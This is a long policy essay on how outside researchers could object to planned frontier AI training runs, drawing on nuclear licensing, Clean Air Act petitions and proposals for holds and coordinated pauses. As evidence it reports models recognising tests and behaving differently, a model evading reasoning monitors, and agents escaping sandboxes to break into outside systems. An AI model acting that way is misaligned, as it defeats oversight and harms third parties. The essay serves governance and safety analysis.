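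Redacted summaries are the easiest safeguard to provide but also the easiest to misuse, because readers cannot judge what is missing. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, for instance, it saw examples that the public cannot see, and because of them it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A summary is a reasonable way to inform the public, but the objector and whoever decides the objection should see the original. The regulator could also require the developer to justify each redaction and set a date for it to expire.

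A confidentiality order protects dangerous knowledge less well than it protects trade secrets. A court can award a company damages if its trade secrets leak, but nobody can recall leaked instructions for making a pathogen. Access to such material should depend on expertise, as it does in Anthropic's arrangement with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Most objections to a training run would not require this material. The university researcher, for example, could show that the tests lacked monitoring without reading any of the test questions.

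Secure access can also expose a source. If only five employees know that the tests will go unmonitored and an objection mentions it, the developer knows whom to suspect. The source could instead tell the regulator in confidence, and the regulator could demand the monitoring plans for every stage of the run and put them in the reading room. The researcher would then cite the official copy, and the developer could not easily tell whether an employee had disclosed anything.

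## What evidence an objection would need

Once the university researcher can cite the training plan, they can easily show what the developer intends to do. Showing what the model will do is much harder, because nobody can test it before it exists. The researcher can forecast the model's behaviour from earlier models, trends and incidents, or point to a defect in the plan itself. Evidence of a defect is usually stronger, since the regulator can check it in existing documents.

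### Tests of the previous model

If the previous model could break into well-defended systems, a successor trained with more computing power on similar data probably can too. The previous model's test results therefore set a rough minimum for the new model's abilities, but not a maximum. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and behavioural tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Behaviour is harder to forecast than ability, because a new reward design can teach a model to cheat even if its predecessor was honest.

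A developer can gather evidence about a planned run by training a smaller version first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company was holding its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained at smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. An objector should ask for results like these. They are the closest thing to a test of the planned run, though they could miss a sudden change at full size.

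Models also increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's November system card, which records that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi expects test results to become more misleading over time, so that similar scores for a newer model would mean it had become worse.

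OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often thought about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is in a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so a test may rank two models correctly and still give a poor estimate of how often either one will misbehave. Test results therefore cannot prove a developer's claim that a model is safe or an objector's claim that it is dangerous. A model that behaved alarmingly in a test may have thought the exercise was a game.

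### Trends and past incidents

A trend forecast extends the line through earlier models' scores. This works until the slope changes, as it did at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Extending the old line by a year would have forecast only about half of the progress that followed.

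METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. A forecast based on planned compute would therefore also have missed it. A general index also doesn't show which dangerous skills a model will gain. An objector can use a trend to argue that the new model will probably be better at hacking than the current one, but not that it will be able to break into a particular kind of system by March.

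Incidents show that something can happen, but not how often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. These cases would be strong evidence against a new plan that used the same partner and a similar setup, but weaker evidence against one that isolated the model differently.

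The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly the developer searches. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August it found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity. The risk can't be calculated as four in 481 million, because the wider search included much work unlike these tests.

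### Gaps in the plan and weak security

To show that a plan leaves some tests unmonitored, the researcher has to find the page that describes the monitoring. The researcher only has to predict that the new model will be about as capable as existing ones, which few developers would deny.

The researcher can also compare the plan with another developer's practices. Since the Hugging Face incident, which involved Sol and other models, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI has also designed its network so that one compromised program cannot reach the internet by itself. A security engineer could check the plan against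 each of these practices.

But one company's practice is not a legal standard, and a different design might be just as safe. The monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

RAND, a US research organisation, provides a common scale for protection against theft, with five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic names level 4 in its recommendations for the industry. If a developer plans a run below the level it recommends for everyone, an objector can ask why.

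### When a developer seems to have crossed its own line

An objector who relies on the developer's own published threshold does not have to persuade anyone that it is set correctly. Several outside experts made this kind of argument about OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a voluntary policy that sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. If a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, explains that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development"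 at that point until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for the Critical level.

Four days after OpenAI publicly connected its models to the Hugging Face attack, Nolan reported that experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Calvin's question, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

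Johnson also saw the main weakness in the argument. The policy refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. The policy and OpenAI's short public account gave the experts enough reason to raise the question, but they could not answer it without the technical evidence, which they had not seen.

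OpenAI does not seem to have accepted the experts' claim about the model in the attack. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in August the company could not rule out the Critical level for a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the breach. OpenAI had rated its earlier systems High. It kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules and let others continue. In November it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it released both with stronger safeguards. Reaching Critical has therefore led to more precautions rather than a long halt. An objector who proved that a model had reached the threshold would still have to show that the precautions were inadequate.

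A developer also interprets its own policy. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with High cyber risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Such a dispute can become a legal one under California's SB 53.

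But developers can rewrite these frameworks, and OpenAI has announced changes to its own. Calvin accuses Anthropic of abandoning, in the third version of its scaling policy, a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when the science changes every few months, but it makes the thresholds poor grounds for an objection. A regulator could reduce the problem by holding each developer to the version in force when it gave notice of the run.

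### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear. Evidence about a planned run will usually be unclear, so the burden of proof may decide more objections than the evidence does.

US drug law put the burden of proof on manufacturers after a disaster in 1937. A company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine was poisonous and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to clear thalidomide because the company's evidence was inadequate. She did not have to prove that the drug caused birth defects, which doctors had not yet established.

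Belfield's proposed safety cases could eventually work the same way, because a run would go ahead only if the regulator could be sure that the risks were low enough. The researcher in the example could then win by showing that the safety case ignored the tests after training. If the researcher had the burden of proof instead, they would have to show that the unmonitored tests were dangerous, and the developer could win by saying nothing.

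The developer should probably bear the burden of proof, because it chose the plan and holds most of the evidence. But a company cannot prove that an untrained model will never do harm, so if the regulator demanded certainty, every objection would become a veto. The law therefore also needs a standard of proof, which sets how convincing the evidence must be. The table lists three common standards from weakest to strongest.

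| Standard | What it takes to meet it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to suspect | Specific facts that make the risk worth investigating, even if it may turn out not to exist | A qualified alert from the EU's scientific panel |
| Substantial evidence | Evidence that a reasonable person could accept as enough, even if another would not | US courts reviewing the factual findings of many agencies |
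| More likely than not | A probability above 50% | Most civil cases in the US and the UK |

Only "more likely than not" sets a numerical threshold. "Substantial evidence" is also a slightly awkward fit, because courts use it to review someone else's decisions rather than to make their own. Both sides in a dispute can have substantial evidence, but at most one can be more likely than not to be right.

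What the objector has to prove matters even more than the standard of proof. If the researcher had to show that the run would more likely than not cause a catastrophe, a run with a 40% chance of catastrophe would go ahead. But if the researcher had to show only that the plan more likely than not left some dangerous tests unmonitored, a single page of the plan could be enough evidence. A sensible rule would let objectors prove defects like this, then require the developer to show that the run was acceptably safe despite them.

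### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Nobody has to file a safety case for a training run today, but Anthropic's August risk report is structured like one. In numbered claims, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations would very probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from narrower problems. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training and an assessment of the models themselves. Some of this evidence supports only "somewhat unlikely" on its own. Together, it can justify "very unlikely", but only if it would not all fail for the same reason, such as a model recognising tests.

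In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

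The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that METR later received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

If the same evidence came up in a dispute over a training run, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. An objector who had to show a high risk would fail because METR's best guess was that the risk was low, and a developer that had to rule out misalignment would fail because METR found the evidence far from adequate for that.

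METR's main reason for agreeing, that the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, also becomes weaker with every new frontier run, because developers usually start these runs to get a more capable model. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. By the time METR published its review of the July models on 20 October, Anthropic had already trained at least one successor.

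More access helped only partly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In the separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, METR noted that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not easily check METR's judgement.

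The state of the science makes such evidence harder to produce. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of outside auditors "verifying" safety while companies make few structured claims that anyone could test. These problems are equally good reasons to distrust a confident safety case and an objector who puts a precise probability on disaster.

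### The nuclear test for a specific objection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a working rule for separating specific objections from general fears. Someone who wants a hearing on a reactor licence must show standing and file at least one "contention", a precise claim about what is wrong with the application. Under the regulation 10 CFR 2.309, each contention must contain or show six things:

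1. a specific statement of the legal or factual issue;
2. a brief explanation of the basis for it;
3. that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding;
4. that it is material, meaning that it could affect a finding the NRC has to make;
5. the facts or expert opinions that support it, with references to sources;
6. a genuine dispute with the applicant, with references to the disputed parts of the application or to required information that the applicant left out.

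The NRC applies a seventh requirement only to hearings shortly before certain new reactors start operating. It rejects a contention that fails any requirement, but the objector does not have to prove the contention at this stage or present the facts as sworn evidence. If the contention gets a hearing, the applicant generally has the burden of proof, and the standard is "more likely than not".

The Commission describes the rule as "strict by design". It tightened the requirements in 1989, after licensing boards had spent months on contentions with little support. In 2008, the board in the licence renewal case for the Indian Point plant near New York City admitted 15 of more than 100 contentions. That case attracted an unusual number of objections, and New York State filed many of them with its own lawyers and experts, so the figure is not a general admission rate, but it does show that even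 well-funded objectors lose many claims at this stage.

The researcher's objection could meet the same test. The illustrative draft below cites pages from an imaginary plan for the example run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Each paragraph addresses the requirement with the same number.

> 1. The run should not start until the developer extends automated monitoring to every test in which the model can execute code or use a network.
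> 2. The plan provides monitoring during training (page 31) but not during the hacking tests that follow (page 44). The developer will switch off the model's usual safeguards for those tests, and without monitoring, staff might not notice if the model escaped from the sandbox.
> 3. The tests are part of the plan the developer submitted for this run.
> 4. The regulator must decide whether the developer can detect and stop unauthorised access to outside systems. It cannot conclude that the developer can do so during tests that nobody monitors.
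> 5. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during unmonitored tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and it now monitors all such tests of its most capable models. A statement from a security engineer is attached.
> 6. The developer writes on page 45 that the sandbox makes monitoring unnecessary. The objector disputes this because OpenAI also relied on isolation and its agents got past it.

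The developer can answer this objection by extending the monitoring, and the objector makes no prediction that the model will escape. In nuclear cases, an objection about missing information normally becomes moot once the applicant supplies that information. An objection that AI is advancing too fast would fail almost every requirement, even if true.

The fourth requirement, that the issue be material, would be the hardest to transfer to AI training. Nuclear law sets out what the NRC must find before it grants a licence, so a board can tell whether an issue is material. No law in force sets out equivalent findings for AI training, and without them the regulator could dismiss almost any objection as immaterial.

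### How often objections would be wrong

Even careful reviewers would object to some safe runs. Suppose that 5% of planned runs are dangerous, and that reviewers object to 80% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 planned runs, they would object to 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 objections, or about 30%, would be right.

Even if reviewers catch four in five dangerous runs, many of their objections can still be wrong, because there are far more safe runs for them to misjudge. In the table, only the number of dangerous runs changes, while the reviewers' skill stays the same.

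| Dangerous runs per 1,000 | Right objections | Wrong objections | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

Whether 30% is tolerable depends on what an objection does. If it only obliges the developer to reply, catching 40 dangerous runs is well worth 95 unnecessary replies. If every objection caused a 30-day hold costing $144 million, the earlier estimate for the example run, each right objection would have to prevent about $340 million of harm on average to make up for the wrong ones. A catastrophe could easily cost more than that, unlike a minor break-in.

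A second check would remove most of the wrong objections. Suppose a decision-maker upholds 80% of the right objections and 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 32 right objections and about 10 wrong ones, so more than three-quarters of those upheld are right. But 18 of the 50 dangerous runs would go ahead, instead of 10. The improvement would also be smaller in practice, because the decision-maker would see much of the same evidence as the reviewers and might make the same mistakes.

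These error rates look less alarming as a yearly count of objections across the industry. If developers started ten large pre-training runs a year, which is consistent with Belfield's description, reviewers would make about one wrong objection a year and one correct objection every two and a half years. Reinforcement learning runs are more frequent and would add objections of both kinds.

Nobody knows how often objections would prevent accidents and how often they would be unnecessary, and a regulator would find this hard to learn. If a developer changes its plan after an objection and nothing goes wrong, the objection may have prevented an accident or been unnecessary. The regulator could at least record whether each objection identified a real gap in the plan, which it can check without waiting for the model to do harm.

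## How an objection would be judged, and whether training would wait

An objection can identify a real gap in a plan without delaying the run. Whether training waits depends on the objection's legal force and on what happens if the decision on it is late.

### Four strengths of objection

| Strength | What the recipient has to do | Does training wait? | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | No | Embedded evaluators' findings at OpenAI and Anthropic (voluntary) |
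| Duty to answer | Reply in writing, with reasons, by a deadline | No | UK super-complaints (law in force) |
| Hold | Decide before the hold expires | Yes, for a limited time | The emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest (proposal) |
| Veto | Change the plan or abandon it | Yes, with no time limit | The US Environmental Protection Agency's power over states' air pollution permits (law in force) |

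Advice has more influence if it is public. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Sweden's Council on Legislation. Before parliament votes on a proposed law, the council's senior judges state publicly whether it is sound. They cannot stop the law, but a government that ignores their advice has to do so openly.

A duty to answer puts little burden on the developer and forces someone to read the objection. But the developer can start the run the day after sending its answer, or even before. A hold prevents this, but it delays the developer even if the objection turns out to be wrong. A veto would let one outsider, or a rival paying that outsider, block a run without convincing anybody. A hold is therefore probably the most that an outside researcher should be able to get, and only for an objection that has passed some initial check.

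### One objection from filing to publication

The table follows the university researcher's objection to the unmonitored hacking tests, starting on day −67, when the confidential documents arrived. It counts days from the planned start of pre-training, and all its time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Researcher | 25 days from receiving the documents | −42 |
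| Screening | Regulator | 5 days | −37 |
| Reply | Developer | 10 days | −27 |
| Decision | Regulator | 13 days | −14 |
| Appeal | The losing side, then an appeal panel | 3 days to file, 10 to decide | −1 |
| Publication | Regulator | 7 days | 6 |

At screening, the regulator checks only whether the objection is specific, relevant and supported, as in US nuclear licensing. The developer then accepts the objection or contests it. Developers would probably accept many objections, because extending the monitoring may take less effort than arguing about it. A developer that contests one has to supply evidence, for instance that its sandbox is much better isolated than OpenAI's was.

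The regulator could reject the objection, uphold it or let the run start with conditions. Conditions would suit this case. The tests come after 174 days of pre-training, so the developer could start on day 0 and extend the monitoring before then. The researcher asked for the whole run to wait, but the regulator would need to delay only the dangerous stage.

An appeal panel could not hear all the evidence again in ten days, but it could check whether the regulator followed its own rules and gave reasons that the evidence supports. The regulator would then publish the outcome without the confidential details, so that later objectors could see which arguments had succeeded and developers could point to questions already settled.

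If everyone meets these deadlines, the regulator settles the objection before training starts, and no hold is needed. If the regulator is late, the law has to determine whether the run can start anyway. The regulator could defeat an objection by doing nothing if the run were allowed to start, or block training by doing nothing if the run had to wait indefinitely. One compromise is an automatic hold of at most 30 days, only for objections that have passed screening.

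### The Clean Air Act petition

US air pollution law has given outsiders a right to challenge permits since 1990, and is an example of how such a right works when a government agency is slow. Power stations, refineries and other large fixed sources of pollution need an operating permit, usually from a state. The state sends the proposed permit to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has 45 days to object if the permit does not comply with the Clean Air Act.

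If EPA does not object to a permit, the U.S. Code's *Notification to Administrator and contiguous States* gives "any person" the next 60 days to petition it to object. EPA must grant or deny the petition within 60 days. The petitioner has the burden of proof, but EPA must object if the petitioner demonstrates that the permit breaks the law. The petitioner can challenge a denial in court.

A permit that the state has already issued stays in force while EPA considers the petition. If EPA then objects, it must modify, terminate or revoke the permit, and the state has 90 days to submit a revised version. If the state does not, EPA itself decides on the permit. A petitioner thus has a right only to an answer from EPA, which has something close to a veto over the state.

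States must also respond in writing to significant public comments on a draft permit, and send the response to EPA with the proposed permit, under EPA's *Final Revisions to the Petition Provisions of the Title V Permitting Program*. By the time someone petitions, there is already a written exchange about the disputed point. EPA's public guide, *Title V Petitions*, tells petitioners to explain why the state's response was inadequate.

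EPA rarely meets its 60-day deadline. The *Title V Petition Database* lists 32 petitions filed in 2024. By the last update, in May 2025, EPA had decided 19, none within 60 days. The fastest decision took 83 days and the slowest 191, with a median of 132. EPA granted 12 of the 19 in part and denied seven. Another 12 petitions were still pending past their deadlines, and the petitioners had withdrawn one.

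The delays are long-standing. In 2016 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, petitioned against permits for two coal-fired power stations in North Carolina, and later sued because EPA had not answered. The judge's opinion, *Sierra Club v. McCarthy* (Huvelle, 2017), called it "troubling" that EPA could not come close to the deadline "in this, and every other, case". But the judge accepted that a 30-day deadline was unattainable and gave EPA until 30 June 2017, more than a year after the petitions. In March 2025 another environmental group, the Center for Biological Diversity (2025), sued over three more unanswered petitions.

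Delays can also continue after an objection succeeds. A petitioner in New Mexico had to sue before EPA objected to a permit in July 2011, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Memorandum Opinion*. The state then missed its 90-day deadline, and the decision went back to EPA.

If an AI regulator took 132 days to decide on the researcher's objection, its decision would come on day 90, when pre-training was more than half finished. If the run had to wait for the decision, the developer would lose 90 days instead, which would cost $432 million at the chip price assumed earlier if the chips stood idle. A 30-day limit on the hold would reduce the cost to $144 million, but the run would go ahead for two months before the regulator decided.

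The number of cases may matter as much as the deadline. UK regulators seem to answer super-complaints on time, but they get only about one a year. EPA's 32 petitions each concerned a technical permit that might have hundreds of conditions. An AI regulator would probably get fewer objections than EPA, at least to large pre-training runs.

### A stop written into a contract

A contract could provide for a hold before any law requires one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three stages. Developers would first publish who can stop which decisions. They would then sign a contract giving an outside supervisor, with a team inside each company, the authority to stop certain actions. Finally, a law would make the arrangement permanent.

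A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the developer's board and then to an independent body. Each step would have a time limit, which the proposal does not specify. If the manager had one day and the board three, a concern about the alert at OpenAI on 27 June would have reached the independent body by 1 July, six days before the company restarted the tests. But someone would have had to disagree with the on-call staff who advised that the work could continue.

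The supervisor could stop only the actions on a short, published list:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- allowing autonomous agents to operate outside a sandbox.

The list is clear, which should reduce disputes about what the supervisor can do, but it has gaps. In July, OpenAI planned to keep its agents inside the sandbox, but they got out. Because OpenAI had not allowed them to operate outside it, the third item would not have covered the decision to run the tests, even though the proposal cites the incident as a reason for including that item. The first item would miss fine-tuning and reinforcement learning below the threshold. It would help to add tests run with the usual safeguards switched off to the list.

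In an emergency, the supervisor could impose a short stop that only the independent body could extend. The supervisor could reasonably act on weaker evidence than the body would need for a longer stop, because a short stop would cost less. Three days would cost the developer in the example $14.4 million if its chips stood idle. The developer would have a right to a fast appeal. A public record would list every override, who made it and why. The proposal does not settle who could override a stop or who would hear the appeal. If the developer's chief executive could override a stop, it would be only advisory, though the override would be public.

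The independent body is also described in two incompatible ways. An appendix describes it as a small organisation that judges whether developers have given adequate public answers about who controls their decisions, with no power to stop anything. Yet the same body would have to extend emergency stops. That requires legal authority and technical experts available within days, and the contract would have to provide both.

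The stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed the contract, as a treaty takes effect after enough countries have ratified it. The first company to sign would therefore not have to slow down alone. But reluctant companies could easily prevent the stops by keeping the number of signatures below the threshold, even while praising the contract.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract is weakest when the stakes are high. A developer facing a halt to years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers should make supervision a condition of doing business. This might constrain a developer that needs to raise money or rent chips, but not one that already has enough money and chips.

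Outside researchers would have no formal place in this design, since the ladder starts with the supervisor's team. The contract could give them one by requiring the supervisor to answer their objections in writing, including when it decides not to stop the run.

### Coordinated pausing

The idea that several developers should pause together dates back to at least 2023, when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Coordinated pausing* by Alaga and Schuett. Under their plan, a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, the developer pauses work on it and similar models, and other developers are notified and do the same. They analyse the problem, add safeguards and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

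During a pause, developers would stop training the model, including fine-tuning, and delay any scheduled runs for similar models. They would also suspend releases, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. The plan doesn't specify how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause.

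| Version | Reason to pause | Main weakness | Closest arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer decides for itself | OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other developers | Competition law, and companies that do not sign | The contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose |
| Shared auditor | An agreement with one auditor that tests several developers' models | Dependence on one auditor's access and judgement | METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic, without a duty to pause |
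| Law | A legal requirement | Developers outside the law's reach | None in force |

Competition law is the main legal obstacle, because rivals who agree to stop producing something may be breaking the law even if they have good reasons. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party, such as an auditor or regulator, could pass on the warning to avoid some of these concerns. Competition law could also affect a contract between developers that takes effect once enough of them have signed.

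Coordinated pausing starts when a model fails a test, so a researcher's argument about a planned run cannot trigger it. It could still apply to a run that has not started if the new model is similar enough to one that failed. An objector could then cite the failed test and ask why the developer had not delayed the run. Part of this process happened informally in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find break-ins by its own models. But no agreement required either company to pause because of what the other had found.

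### When a hold is worth its cost

A regulator deciding whether to impose a hold has to compare a definite cost with an uncertain benefit. The hold pays for itself on average if

p × r × H > C

where p is the chance that the run will cause serious harm, r is the share of that harm the hold would avert, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the delay. The left side is the harm the hold can be expected to prevent.

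Suppose a hold would cost $1 billion and would avert a fifth of the $100 billion in harm that a dangerous run would cause. The hold would then prevent $20 billion of harm if the run is dangerous, so it is worth imposing if p, the probability that the run is dangerous, is more than 5%. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the other numbers.

| Case | C | r | H | Hold pays if p exceeds |
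|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $1 billion | 0.2 | $100 billion | 5% |
| 30-day hold on the example run | $144 million | 0.2 | $100 billion | 0.7% |
| Smaller harm | $1 billion | 0.2 | $10 billion | 50% |
| Developer makes little use of the delay | $1 billion | 0.01 | $100 billion | Never |

The last row shows why a hold needs a purpose. If the developer just waits and then runs the same plan, the hold delays the harm but prevents little of it. A hold to add monitoring or close a network connection is easier to justify, because the regulator knows what should change and can end the hold once it has.

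A pause may also cost less than the price of idle chips suggests. Alaga and Schuett recommend that developers plan other work for their computers in case of a pause. A developer that can use its chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments mainly loses time on the delayed model.

Objections can help the regulator choose which runs to hold. In the earlier example, 5% of all planned runs were dangerous, compared with about 30% of those that reviewers objected to. If every dangerous run would cause the $100 billion harm, holding all runs would only break even, while holding those with objections would save about six times what it cost. These figures depend on invented error rates, but the rule still helps work out what someone would have to believe to support a particular hold.

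A cost-benefit comparison leaves out several things that could change the answer. A permanent loss of control over AI cannot sensibly be priced, and society could not recover from it and do better next time. A developer can still start a delayed run later, so when the numbers are close, the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to wait. But the same reasoning applies at the end of each hold, so it would justify waiting forever unless the regulator sets conditions for ending the hold.

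Delaying a useful model also postpones its benefits, such as new medicines or repairs to insecure software. The public bears this loss, so a developer's own estimate of C will omit it. If the loss were worth another $1 billion in the basic example, the break-even point would rise to 10%. It would also rise to 10% if rivals kept training and their models caused half the harm that the hold would otherwise have prevented.

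The developer bears most of C, while other people would suffer most of H. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore delay too few runs, which is a reason not to leave every pause to the company's judgement.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company mainly wanted time to protect the weights and improve alignment, and no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays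 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic says it has kept working during the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers. Smaller-scale research has continued, which should recover some of the lost time. This suggests that r was well above zero, though nobody outside the company can estimate it.

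A six-week delay also sets back progress more than it used to. If the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated applied evenly to the delayed work, six weeks of delay would lose as much progress as 11 weeks did a year before. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. A public register with planned start dates, like the one in the earlier example,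 would let outsiders check such a claim.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. He also wanted companies to use the time to add serious preventative controls.

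Anthropic has also voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety, alignment and security work. This exception may be difficult to apply, since a tool that finds faults in training code could make a model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides how to classify the work.

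Amodei proposes that US federal law go further and require developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help improve its successors. According to UA.News, an agency could extend this period considerably, and safety work would have narrow exceptions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts consider the plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI that people cannot control.

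Both waiting periods begin after a model's training has finished and restrict how the company uses the model, so neither puts a planned run on hold. But a 60-to-90-day wait would give outsiders a good opportunity to object to the next run, because evaluators could test the finished model before the company used it to help build its successor. The illustrative procedure takes 76 days from notice to decision, so it would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

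### Serial objections

Opponents of a run could file one objection after another until the developer gave up or released its model too late to compete. The Clean Air Act discourages this tactic by limiting petitions to points that someone raised "with reasonable specificity" during the public comment period. A petitioner can add a new point only if raising it then was impracticable or the grounds for it arose later. The same rule for training runs would prevent an objector from saving arguments to obtain a second hold, but would still allow an objection based on a dangerous test result halfway through training.

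EPA has dealt with repeated filings by answering them together. In the summer of 2000 it received at least 35 petitions against one planned plant in New York State, some from people who filed several times. It decided them all on the same day in May 2001. An AI regulator could combine the objections to a run in the same way and allow only one hold for all the points raised before training.

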